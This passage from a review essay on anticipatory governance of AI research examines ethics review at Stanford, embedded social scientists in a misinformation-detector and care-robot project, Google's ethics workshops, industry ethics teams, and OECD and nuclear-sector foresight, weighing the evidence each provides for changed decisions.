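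These results raise some of the same doubts as STIR's. The organisers designed the survey and wrote up the results, though people outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews. The organisers had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. A few people had also applied partly because of the review. Researchers may also have been thinking about their reputations, as 73% thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer recalled that the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel.

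Even so, the review took only two hours and a page of writing, compared with the 12 weeks that an embedded researcher spends in a laboratory, so a few solid changes from 16 interviews is a reasonable result. The most common complaint was that researchers wanted more help. Several found it hard to look for flaws in their own proposals with so little guidance, and one said the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Another came to see the second round of replies as busywork.

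### From 2021 to 2026

The programme grew after its first year. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had begun to ask for reviews that no funder required, and that the organisers were expanding into other areas of engineering and technology. By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, together worth more than $67 million in AI research funds, according to a submission to the NSF by the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2024).

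Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. Privacy came up in 45%, compared with at most five of the 35 seed proposals in the first year. Part of that rise may come from how people sorted the issues, since the first count placed data privacy under matters for an IRB. Neither count has a separate category for AI systems that escape their developers' control, perhaps because few university projects build systems where this is a serious worry.

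The submission also describes a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While using the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realised that somebody could run their tool in reverse to design poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel pressed for more. After consulting federal policy makers, industry leaders and other scientists, they found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then began developing guidance to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is better evidence than a survey answer because the researchers did a good deal of work that nobody required. However, the submission counts risks but does not report how many of the 160 projects changed or how many the panel declined to support.

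The review was still required in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 one-year awards of up to $75,000 each, and applicants had to include a one-page ESR statement. The panel's recommendation was one of seven selection criteria, which also included novelty and intellectual merit.

### Refusals, panels and promises

A refusal would have deprived SPICE of its only outdoor trial, which had no obvious substitute, but the project could have continued the rest of its research. A Stanford applicant could lose an entire grant. That is a modest sum for a seed project, but the panel also reviewed six larger awards in its first year. For a sense of scale, Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* pays winning teams up to $500,000 in the first year and up to $2 million more over the next two years.

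Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can seek money elsewhere. This also limits the review's power, since an applicant who seriously disagreed with the panel could take the project to another funder, and a company building frontier AI has no public funder that could withhold money.

The panels also differed in how independent they were of the people they judged. The SPICE panel was independent of the project, and its members had expertise in social science, atmospheric science and aerospace engineering. Stanford's panel has drawn on departments from anthropology to medicine, but its members are the applicants' colleagues. The organisers keep the first comments anonymous to protect working relationships. They also concede that the lack of community representatives is an obvious limitation. A medical researcher said in an interview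 that an IRB that approved harmful experiments would be in real trouble, whereas the ESR would face no such consequences. The researcher therefore doubted how much authority the ESR should have.

The biggest difference is that the SPICE team had to do the extra work and return for a second review before it could have the money, while Stanford researchers receive theirs once they have made acceptable promises. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check the commitments each year as part of researchers' reports to the funder. The 2026 call for seed grants lists findings, impact, future plans and publications as topics for the final report, but not the ethical commitments. These grants last only a year, so researchers have already received the money and finished the project when they submit that report. If the institute held back a small part of each grant until researchers had accounted for their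 promises, it would have something closer to a stage gate, and a record of how many promises they had kept.

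## Social scientists inside academic AI projects

EPSRC, which held back the money for the SPICE balloon, now requires many of its grant applications to address responsible innovation, but deliberately leaves researchers to work out how. At REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, two social scientists used that freedom to join a team building an AI tool to detect misinformation. One of them, Richard Owen, had helped to write the framework drawn from SPICE. Unlike SPICE, the project had no stage gate, and the data scientists were free to decline.

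### Eight months on a misinformation detector

Domínguez Hernández and Owen (2024) describe their collaboration with two data scientists in *We have opened a can of worms*. They joined near the start of the technical work but after the project had won its funding, so its plan made no allowance for them. For about eight months they met regularly with the data scientists, who explained how they were building the tool. The four drew mind maps of the process and wrote about it together. Their meetings covered the whole design, from the definition of misinformation to what a social media company might do with the results, whereas the decision protocol starts from a choice a scientist currently faces.

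The tool was a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new items into categories. Its examples were about 13,000 claims that 115 fact-checking organisations had examined and more than 20 million Twitter posts related to those claims (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023, *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*).

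The data scientists had treated the fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth. When the social scientists questioned this, the data scientists agreed that fact-checkers sometimes contradict one another. An earlier study of two large American fact-checking organisations found that they rarely checked the same statements and agreed little on ambiguous ones. Verdicts also change over time. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the idea that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, but fact-checkers changed their position in 2021 as calls for an investigation grew. During the controversy, Facebook's system wrongly labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation. A classifier trained on outdated verdicts could repeat such mistakes on a large scale.

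The data scientists also had to reduce many kinds of verdict to two categories, "factual" and "misinformation". They counted "half true" as misinformation, dropped inconclusive verdicts, and kept only claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous. This gave them cleaner examples but removed the disputed claims, where a wrong label could do a lot of harm.

Fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods, so about 95% of the claims were misinformation. A program that called every claim false would therefore be right 95% of the time. To avoid this trap, the data scientists reported an F1-score for each category. It combines precision, the share of items the program puts in a category that really belong there, with recall, the share of that category's items that the program finds:

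F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The program that calls everything false would score zero on the factual category because it finds no true claims. But even when a tool scores well, the precision it needs depends on how a platform uses it. Removing posts automatically requires high precision, since each false alarm may silence someone telling the truth. A platform with human moderators can accept more false alarms to catch more misinformation.

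### What changed in the detector

Everyone in the group accepted that these problems were real. One data scientist asked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" The group disagreed about how to respond. The data scientists thought larger and better-balanced data could offset the tool's limitations, and they considered the wider social issues outside the project's remit. The social scientists doubted that more data would be enough.

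They settled on recommending that developers in the field publish the assumptions, institutional ties and funding behind a model, and retest it as verdicts change. They also suggested that developers compare models that had learned from different fact-checkers. This would show how much the choice of fact-checker affects the results, but it remained a proposal.

The data scientists' clearest practical step was to publish their data-collection code so that others could see the choices they had made. It is hard to credit the meetings with this, because machine-learning researchers often release code anyway, and Domínguez Hernández and Owen say that the project's first technical publications did not mention the collaboration. They add that the data scientists had already recognised and dealt with some of the problems. The case is decent evidence of a change in talk, the first step on the ladder.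 The evidence for a changed decision is weak, and there is no evidence that the classifier itself works differently.

Domínguez Hernández and Owen partly blame the timing. The data scientists had fixed deadlines and publication goals, while the collaboration was open-ended, so some of its findings arrived after the technical papers had come out. The centre helped by giving the social scientists a mandate and resources, but did not require the data scientists to change their schedule. Domínguez Hernández and Owen think the collaboration depended mostly on the data scientists' goodwill.

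Researchers who are willing to address social questions may not have time to do much about them. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fairness in AI. The interviewees took up social questions to some extent, but writing proposals, securing staff, obtaining data and producing papers left little room for work outside their own discipline. The sample is narrow, since most of the ten belonged to a single EU-funded project. Still, the findings suggest that if social scientists are to affect a project's results, they should be included in its original plan and timetable.

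### Four years with a care robot

The Responsible Robotics project at the Technical University of Munich had much more time. From 2020 to 2024, its social scientists, ethicists and lawyers worked with the Geriatronics Initiative, a group of engineers developing robots to support older people. The engineers' main project was GARMI, a humanoid robot for tasks such as emergency assistance, remote medical examinations and rehabilitation. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz et al., 2024) describes the collaboration from the participants' point of view, and its co-authors include robotics researchers.

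The Responsible Robotics team arrived two years after the initiative began, when the engineers were working on their first prototype. They had missed the decision to build a humanoid robot, but the design could still change. Two robotics researchers from the initiative joined the team as full members, paid from its grant, and acted as go-betweens. The team met every week and held larger meetings every quarter. They also attended the engineers' planning meetings, presented their own research there, interviewed the engineers and, when pandemic rules allowed, visited the laboratory.

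Members built working relationships through small joint tasks. In 2022 they shared a stand at a trade fair, where the ethicists and social scientists also asked companies about their ethics practices. In 2023 they taught a four-day course to 20 students and planned research together during it. Doctoral students from different fields commiserated about their degrees. Breuer and colleagues admit that these activities did not transform anyone's research, but credit them with building the trust that later work required.

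When the engineers met nurses and nursing students, they showed them videos of the robot, told them there was nothing to fear, and had them operate a robot arm in a simulated examination. The engineers asked for feedback, but the sessions were mainly meant to get people to accept the robot. The social scientists objected that the engineers could learn little about nursing this way. They arranged a workshop in which three engineers and three nursing experts built Lego models while discussing the future of care robots.

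Accounts of the workshop's effect differ. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on the project, write in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* that participants agreed on a framework for responsible robotics, which then guided the technical work. Breuer and colleagues say only that modest events like this one "planted seeds" for greater openness among the engineers.

### The data recorder

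The best evidence of a changed design comes from a data recorder for GARMI. The ethicists had been working on what responsibility means when people share tasks with robots. The lawyers raised the more immediate question of who would be accountable if the robot hurt somebody. To answer that, an investigator would have to reconstruct the incident, so the engineers proposed a recorder. The team then held focus groups with healthcare workers and the public, and concluded that people without technical training should also be able to understand the recording. They therefore added a tool that displays the robot's behaviour visually, and they limited how much data the recorder would keep.

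This is a specific decision with a traceable history, so the case reaches the second step. It reaches the third, a changed product, to the extent that the engineers built the recorder into the robot. Breuer and colleagues say the team decided to "design and implement" it, while Willem and colleagues describe the result as published design requirements. Evidence for the fourth step would be a nurse or an investigator using the recorder after a real accident, which neither account reports. Engineers worried about liability might have thought of a recorder on their own, but they seem less likely to have designed it for nurses and patients. That focus on nurses and patients is probably the clearest contribution of the social research.

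In focus groups with the public, the team presented ordinary scenes based on current research, but participants kept turning to superintelligence and to robots that would replace human nurses entirely. This disappointed the robotics researchers, who wanted design advice. The social scientists found it interesting, mainly as a lesson about their methods and the influence of the media.

### Other projects in medicine and computing

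Responsible Robotics is one of seven health projects in which the Munich group has used this approach since 2019. *Embedded ethics*, an earlier proposal for medical AI, calls for regular exchanges between ethicists and developers throughout a project. Willem and colleagues report results from several of the other projects.

| Project | What the embedded researchers did | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
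| Diagnosis in dermatology and radiology | Held workshops on the intended uses and limits of models and data | A published paper gained a fuller account of its limitations and a model card, a short summary of a model's uses and performance | 2, for the publication |
| Advice on moral dilemmas in hospitals | Looked for relevant factors missing from the data | The software was to consider quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy | 2, perhaps 3 |
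| Detection of abnormalities in chest X-rays | Compared performance by sex, race and age | The gap between men and women was larger among older patients, to the disadvantage of older women | 1 |
| Brain implants | Observed researchers and their patients | The project needed plans for what happens to patients when a trial ends | 1 |

Other researchers can repeat the X-ray measurement, so it is stronger evidence than an interview about changed attitudes. It is on the first step only because finding a bias does not remove it. In the hospital project, an ethicist was one of the four people who designed the software. That may be why ethical questions affected the design so directly, but it makes the project a poor test of what an outsider can achieve.

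A Danish case began even earlier in a product's life. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026), in *Before Deployment*, follow Apollo, a commercial AI tool that analyses brain scans while the patient is still in the scanner. In 2019 the company and a hospital had not decided what the tool should do there. Over a series of meetings and workshops, clinicians and developers agreed to limit it to flagging urgent cases, with doctors remaining responsible for the diagnosis. This is a change at the second step, but the study doesn't show that the social research caused it, since doctors had their own reasons to keep control of diagnosis. Nielsen was both a doctoral researcher and a project manager at the company, so her employer had a stake in the negotiations she studied.

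*Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* describes something close to a CTA workshop, held in the Netherlands in June 2024, where 17 people spent three hours discussing AI in radiology. They listed moral and economic concerns, wrote scenarios for 2040, and discussed opportunities and obstacles. Patient representatives took part, whereas no patients had attended van Merkerk's workshops on medical chips. The results come from recordings of the discussion, which don't show what participants did afterwards. Van Merkerk's telephone calls two months after his workshops were a better test of that. The radiology workshop therefore belongs on the first step.

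In Aachen, social scientists have tried to work with a whole regional cluster, NeuroSys, which brings together researchers, companies and local organisations to develop neuromorphic hardware, computer chips whose design imitates the brain. In *Integrating ethics and society in innovation ecosystems*, Neudert, Böschen and Smolka reflect on their attempt to make the cluster's governance more responsible. *Anticipatory Alignment Work* (Smolka, Neudert and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that technology assessment and anticipatory governance are meant to align technology with society's values, yet researchers know too little about how this happens in practice. Its co-authors, including Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the SPICE panel, have spent years developing these methods.

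### Absorbed or shut out

A technical team may absorb an embedded critic, who then helps the team reach its goals and stops questioning them, or it may shut the critic out and carry on as before. Breuer and colleagues collect earlier examples of both. Some embedded social scientists came under pressure to produce material for grants and help bring a technology to market, while others had little meaningful contact with the research. In the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, social scientists struggled to win engineers' trust and influence the programme's direction.

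The British collaboration shows a mild form of exclusion. The data scientists accepted the social scientists' invitation to collaborate and made time for it, but they published their first results without the insights it produced. Domínguez Hernández and Owen did not want to antagonise developers by policing their ethics, but they also worried that their involvement would become a box-ticking exercise that made the tool look responsible. Because they led the writing, they also worried that they might attribute their own criticisms to the data scientists.

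In Munich, the greater risk was that the social scientists would be absorbed into the engineering project. They persuaded the engineers to consult nurses more seriously, but accepted the aim of designing a better robot. When members of the public raised the possibility that robots would replace nurses, the team treated it as outside the study's scope. This was reasonable for a study of one assistance robot, but raising such questions is part of the purpose of technology assessment, and here the public did so more readily than the project team.

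Researchers can avoid influencing a team, or being influenced by it, by staying out of its decisions. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher joined the daily meetings of a team developing a large language model and could read its internal messages, but avoided influencing its final design choices. This may give a more reliable account of how the team works, but it gives up the influence on design that CTA seeks.

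Researchers who do want influence have suggested several remedies. Responsible Robotics had its own grant, divided equally among its partner departments, so the engineers could not end the work by withdrawing their money. Its members also alternated between criticising the engineers and helping them. Domínguez Hernández and Owen recommend that social scientists examine their own assumptions as well as the developers', and that both groups write up the results together, with time to object to drafts. Willem and colleagues found that technical teams often wanted embedded researchers to act as an ethics board. They advise agreeing on the role at the start and funding at least one full-time post for the whole project.

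These proposals come from experience, and nobody has compared projects that adopted them with projects that didn't. Independent funding protects a critic from dismissal but doesn't make anyone listen. The British social scientists also had their own resources, and the detector hardly changed. The most promising difference in Munich may be that the social research team included two robotics researchers, who helped run the focus groups. According to Breuer and colleagues, these two changed their approach to nurses and other users more than the other engineers did, but they were also the only engineers the project paid to take an interest in the social research.

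Joint writing lets developers correct mistakes, but it also means that the people judging the collaboration took part in it and have to agree on every sentence. The doctoral students in Munich also found it harder to keep up the shared work as their degrees advanced, because universities gave them little credit for it.

Commercial secrecy makes outside checks harder still. Willem and colleagues, who note that some partners want to protect inventions and trade secrets, advise embedded researchers to respect confidentiality so that others on the project will speak openly. A critic who agrees to this may learn more about a project but be able to publish less about it.

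## Ethics workshops with engineering teams at Google

Commercial secrecy is less of an obstacle when the people asking the questions work for the same company as the engineers. Between 2019 and 2025, Google staff with experience in ethics ran more than 70 workshops for the company's product and research teams, with about 1,000 participants. They called the programme Moral Imagination, meaning the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new concerns or options. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) report what they learned from it, mostly about how such workshops go wrong.

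Google already had boards that reviewed projects against its AI principles, as well as ethics training for individual employees. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) argue that review boards mostly see a project late in its development, and that training may change one engineer's mind but still leaves that engineer to persuade the rest of the team. Teams at Google also have a lot of freedom to choose a problem and work out a solution before they take a proposal to managers. The workshops therefore bring a whole team together, usually while its product is still an idea or a prototype. This reasoning is close to Fisher's case for midstream modulation, which the paper cites.

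### One workshop from start to finish

A workshop begins when a team lead, product manager or other team member asks for one. A facilitator talks to that person about the project, the team's working relationships and what the team hopes to gain, and checks that the interest is real. The facilitators then write a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where the team's technology is in use and has caused ethical problems. The 2023 version of the method set the story five or ten years ahead.

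*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example about an invented technology. In 2034, a Dublin company called Intentional Rain uses machine learning and control of air pressure to steer rain clouds to a country in drought. Six weeks later, heavy rain has washed away topsoil there, an area to the southeast is getting much less rain, and farmers in a neighbouring country are losing their honeybees. Nobody at the company can tell whether the weather or the model caused these problems.

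A facilitator reads the story aloud without judging anyone in it. Participants then play the farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a United Nations spokesperson. They prepare opening statements and questions for one another and hold a mock public hearing. Afterwards they discuss what mattered most to each group, where the groups' interests conflicted, and what each group should do next.

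Role-play is much cheaper than finding and inviting the people affected, but it is a poor substitute. An engineer playing a farmer can work out that the farmer would object to losing bees, but may not know enough about farming to raise a less obvious problem. Van Merkerk noticed a similar problem when participants in his workshops spoke confidently about what patients would want. Keeling and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest asking participants whether they did justice to their characters. One aim of the exercise is to show a team whose views it still needs to find out.

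In the second part of the workshop, the team discusses its own project. Facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the project affects, what responsibilities the team has and what it is unsure about. They introduce ideas such as fairness and autonomy when these help people explain a worry. The team also discusses what to do when two values conflict.

The last part produces the team's written commitments, called Responsibility Objectives, to actions such as investigating a risk, changing the design or arranging a review. The team adds these to its existing planning documents, such as its goals for the coming months or the product's list of requirements. The facilitators discuss among themselves how the day went and later check, where they can, whether the team kept its commitments.

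### Why one or two days

Workshops last one or two days, compared with the 12 weeks that STIR's embedded researchers were meant to spend in a laboratory. Lange and colleagues argue that a long stay may be impractical inside a company, and that engineers are more likely to see the point of an exercise that ends in something they can act on. They base this judgement on experience and did not try the longer format for comparison.

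Van Merkerk's workshops were similarly short and led to little action. The Google format has two advantages over his. The participants already work together, so they can continue the discussion the next morning, and before they leave, they write down what they will do.

Lange and colleagues think the success of a short workshop depends on what they call epistemic trust, the extent to which engineers find the workshop, its facilitators and its content credible and worth serious attention. The idea has five dimensions and comes from philosophical work on when it is reasonable to rely on what somebody else says.

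| Dimension | What the engineers believe | One sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethical questions bear on their own project | They refer to the workshop in later technical discussions |
| Inclusivity | Anyone on the team can safely disagree | Junior members speak at length |
| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to deal with | They raise questions of their own |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | They accept challenges to their assumptions |
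| Alignment | The exercise supports their work | They put its results into project documents and act on them |

Trust in this sense is broader than feeling safe to speak, since a team can feel safe and still think the workshop is a waste of time. In Lange and colleagues' model, good design creates trust, which leads people to take part seriously, and serious participation leads to better reasoning and more follow-through.

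This is plausible, but the list of signs makes it hard to test. Trust is supposed to explain, among other outcomes, why teams refer to the workshop later and act on its results. If researchers also count these outcomes as evidence of trust, they will find that trust and follow-through go together even if trust has no effect. A fair test would measure trust by questionnaire at the end of the workshop and then separately check what the team did. Lange and colleagues propose surveys and experiments as future research.

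### How the workshops went wrong

Lange and colleagues identify 24 ways in which a workshop can lose the engineers' trust. They drew these from facilitators' notes and discussions, interviews, workshop materials and one author's observations of ten workshops. They also offer nine design principles, most of them generalized from the facilitators' own fixes.

Some teams expected to be reprimanded. In a workshop for a core computing infrastructure team, one engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints from outside. The facilitators later gathered that earlier corporate training had seemed abstract and remote from engineering. They stopped to explain that they were not there to judge anyone and that the scenario was a way for the team to examine its own choices. People who had been guarded then began to join in. The principle is to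 present the workshop as a joint inquiry and to make sure that everyone on the team has agreed to it, because a team lead may volunteer the team when other members don't want to take part.

In another workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about how the team's networked system worked. Team members exchanged glances, and several withdrew from the discussion. A second facilitator with more technical knowledge admitted the error, then showed that the ethical point still held once the facts were corrected. The team then identified risks in the parts of the system that depended on one another. Lange and colleagues therefore recommend facilitators who know both ethics and engineering, or pairs who together cover both. They add that some workshops did not recover from such mistakes.

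Hierarchy was a problem even in willing teams. One senior manager spoke first, used ethical considerations to justify decisions the team had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone else was supposed to be reflecting in silence. The facilitators began to collect written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were challenging him. Elsewhere, however, quiet participants gave reluctant, minimal answers when the facilitators called on them.

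Engineers also passed responsibility to others, with remarks such as "that's a policy decision". Facilitators try to bring the conversation back to what the team controls. This is sensible, but the engineers may be right, since some decisions belong to lawyers or executives.

Sometimes the planned exercises were the problem. A product team that was rebuilding its software felt the exercises were like a checklist, so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked which technical challenge worried the team most. The answer revealed a conflict the team had been avoiding, between fairness and its plans for handling more users. The team spent the rest of the session on that conflict and revised its commitments for the next development cycle.

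The hardest failure to prevent is co-optation, in which the workshop comes to serve the product's existing goals. One of the nine principles is to present ethics as a way of achieving the team's objectives well, which calms defensive engineers. But a team that values ethics because it helps the product has less reason to listen when the two conflict. Lange and colleagues call this a persistent tension and do not think a workshop can fully resolve it. Embedded researchers in Munich faced a similar tension when they accepted the engineers' aim of building a better robot.

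### What the record can support

The programme's record is informative about the conversations. Interviews with participants support the facilitators' notes to some extent, although the author who collected them also observed the ten workshops and had helped to develop the method. Staff who wanted the programme to succeed also had little reason to invent so many failures. This is reasonable evidence that talk changed, the first step on the ladder, at least in particular workshops. Lange and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred or how often a repair worked.

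There is less evidence for the second step. Lange and colleagues say that teams that put Responsibility Objectives into their planning documents continued to pay attention to them in later project discussions, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. A written commitment is a kind of decision, which is more than van Merkerk's participants came away with. However, teams that cared more from the start were probably also more willing to write commitments down, and continued attention in discussions does not show that a design changed.

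One team drafted its objectives for a business product shortly before a corporate restructuring changed the project, and the company eventually shelved them. The team's presentation and internal website continued to attract interest from neighbouring teams, which Lange and colleagues take as a sign that the workshop's effect was resilient. On the ladder, though, this interest counts only as talk, because the planned changes to the product were dropped.

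The study has no formal measure of outcomes and no comparison group, and the facilitators did not follow up systematically. In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness empirically in other work. The 2026 paper calls its findings practitioner hypotheses and leaves the testing of effects to future research. All the teams volunteered, so the results offer little evidence about teams that would refuse or about compulsory workshops. All seven authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, during at least part of the research, and three own shares in the parent company. To protect confidentiality, the authors describe the projects too vaguely for an outsider to check what happened to them.

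Some of this would be fairly easy to fix. The commitments are already in dated planning documents, so someone outside the programme could count six months later how many the teams had carried out.

### When product teams accept advice

In the workshops, a team advises itself on ethics. More often, companies have AI ethics specialists who must persuade a separate product team. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who had done such work at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products, so the results describe that period.

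Product teams were most willing to act when a lawyer said regulation required it. One interviewee said such legal advice could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Teams also accepted advice that improved the product for many users, such as ways to reduce a chatbot's false statements. A public scandal or an approaching election gave the ethics staff more power for a while, and some used it to start work that continued afterwards.

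Advice usually failed if it required the company to give something up and ignoring it carried no legal threat. A manager working on fairness said that in such cases there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team objected that it was too small a part of the platform to affect the main goals. Deadlines narrowed the options further, because fixes late in development had to be quick. Before one company publicly demonstrated its new products, staff introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms, which broke other systems.

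The clearest dispute concerned a generative AI product. The ethics team feared misuse and wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the feature an exciting selling point. It kept the feature but eventually accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team therefore did change the product, which is the third step on the ladder.

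Measuring a problem was much easier than getting anyone to fix it. One ethics team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to test new features, but a participant remarked that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Many of the ethics staff still thought product managers should make the final decision, and saw their own job as supplying good information.

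Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow form of ethics that survives because it fits the company's existing priorities. They interviewed ethics staff but not the product teams who turned them down, so they heard only one side of these disputes. But the staff criticised their own employers, which makes the account more credible than a company's description of its own processes.

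More recent evidence suggests that the work has become more organised but not much more influential. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published up to August 2025. Companies now have more specialised jobs, more routine fairness testing and better documentation than in 2019. But more than 120 of the studies reported that responsible AI work often came second to other AI development, and regulation was still among the strongest arguments for investing in it. The studies relied heavily on interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what people in these jobs experience than of which methods work. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations with ethics commitments and governance frameworks, and also found a difference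 between how visible the ethics work was and how much influence it had.

These studies make the Google format look more promising in one respect, because the people who write the commitments also do the engineering and don't have to win over another department. But after the workshop they return to the same deadlines and targets, and the facilitators found that teams tended to postpone a workshop when a launch was close.

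### Whether a workshop can end a project

The workshops invite teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem, and for whom. Lange and colleagues say that a team may decide that some of its aims should be given lower priority or "not pursued at all". They do not say that any team has ended a project as a result, and none of the five episodes they describe in detail is such a case. The nearest thing to a cancellation is that the company shelved the ethical objectives after its restructuring.

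The lack of a documented case in which a workshop led a team to stop a project is weak evidence that it never happened. A team that drops an idea in its first month leaves few records, and a company has little reason to publish them. Holding the workshops early should also make stopping easier, because the team has put little into the idea and few people defend it. But the facilitators work for the company and want the team to see ethics as supporting its goals, so they are not well placed to argue that the project should stop.

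*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon them, but 77 of the systems were already in use. This suggests that ethical objections seldom end a project quietly at an early stage, although the database collects public controversies, so systems abandoned after they were in use are bound to dominate it.

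Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 who qualified described 12 projects that their organisations had dropped and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Ethical concerns were a factor in three of the 17 projects, technical and data problems in 14, and lack of resources in nine. In one of the five continued projects, a respondent had warned a client that a system for reading leases might produce false information, but the client preferred an AI product. Few respondents knew of any formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all.

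The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions mean little. It does suggest that a workshop might realistically help end a project by adding an ethical objection to doubts the team already has about cost, data or demand. Chappidi and Singh similarly advise organisations to spell out the full cost of building and maintaining a risky system. They also found that organisations often revive what they have dropped. Malta, for example, halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A team that stops a project for ethical reasons would therefore do well to record those reasons and what would have to change before anyone restarted it.

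## Foresight exercises on AI by governments and with the public

Governments can set rules for every developer, including companies whose managers can overrule their own ethics staff. Governments have adopted the phrase "anticipatory governance" for their work on AI. Their version borrows much from the Arizona centre, but takes place mostly in ministries and expert groups, away from the people who build the technology.

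### The OECD's five elements

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives governments general advice on technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing. It describes anticipation as "getting ahead" of technological developments instead of only managing their risks, and calls for governance that also stimulates innovation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies it to AI, mainly by matching each of the framework's five elements to work that the OECD and its partners were already doing.

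| Element | What the framework asks of governments | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Agree on values and build them into research agendas, design and regulation | The OECD AI Principles and an online catalogue of tools for applying them |
| Strategic intelligence | Look for early signs of change, assess technologies and explore possible futures | A monitor of AI incidents and an expert group on AI futures |
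| Stakeholder engagement | Inform, consult and work with interested groups and the public from an early stage | Blog posts, public consultations and a network of over 400 experts |
| Agile regulation | Try rules out on a small scale, revise them, and use standards and codes of conduct alongside law | Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision |
| International co-operation | Share analysis and agree on common norms | A partnership between the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI |

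The incident monitor uses machine learning to find and classify press reports from around the world of harm or danger from AI. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that press reports probably give an incomplete and unrepresentative picture, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and reports from outside contributors. The monitor mostly records harm that has already happened, so it can give early warning only where a small incident resembles a larger one to come.

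The expert group looks further ahead. Since July 2023 it has reviewed the literature, held discussions and consulted the public. It listed 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and chose priorities among them. The priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, races between developers that leave too little money for safety, and AI systems whose objectives do not match what people want. The policy options range from clearer rules on liability to restrictions on "red line" uses. These priorities are sensible advice, but their publication does not show that any government acted on them.

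The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States use the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws or guidance, but this is little evidence that the OECD's foresight work influences governments. The definition belongs to an intergovernmental recommendation first adopted in 2019, four years before the futures group began.

### What the government version leaves out

The OECD keeps two of Guston's three activities, foresight and engagement, and adds regulation and international co-operation, which no university centre could supply. It largely drops the third, integration with laboratory research, keeping only a recommendation to encourage "interdisciplinary research and engineering" and general advice to consider values when designing research.

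None of the framework's key actions resembles having an embedded researcher ask a scientist about a current decision. For developers who want to build values into their work, Perset and colleagues recommend the online catalogue, which is voluntary to use. The lack of embedded researchers is a serious loss if STIR's results with the decision protocol are even roughly right.

The OECD almost certainly knew about the older methods, since Perset and colleagues thank Douglas Robinson, formerly one of Rip's doctoral researchers, for his comments. The likelier explanation is that its audience is ministries, which can fund a consultation or change a rule but have no say over which dataset an engineer picks.

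The term "engagement" is also used more loosely now. For Guston it meant a two-way exchange, whereas Perset and colleagues count the OECD's blog and its LinkedIn following of more than 30,000 as "informative engagement". But they also advise governments to consult citizens only when there is room to influence the decision and leaders are committed to considering what they hear, a commitment the American citizens' forum of 2008 lacked. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* also recommends involving people while they can still affect what happens next.

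### An observatory for AI in nuclear power

In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) propose anticipatory governance for a single industry. Nuclear engineers are using AI to simulate materials under radiation, design reactor cores and plan maintenance. Some researchers are working on reactors that would need few or no human operators. Staff and students also use chatbots to analyse data and summarise reports, often without any record of it.

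The consequences could take decades to appear. At Fukushima Daiichi, engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both choices made the 2011 accident worse. Verma and Williams fear that decisions about AI could contribute to accidents in the same way. They are also concerned about security (preventing sabotage and theft) and safeguards (preventing the diversion of nuclear material to weapons).

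Their system has five components:

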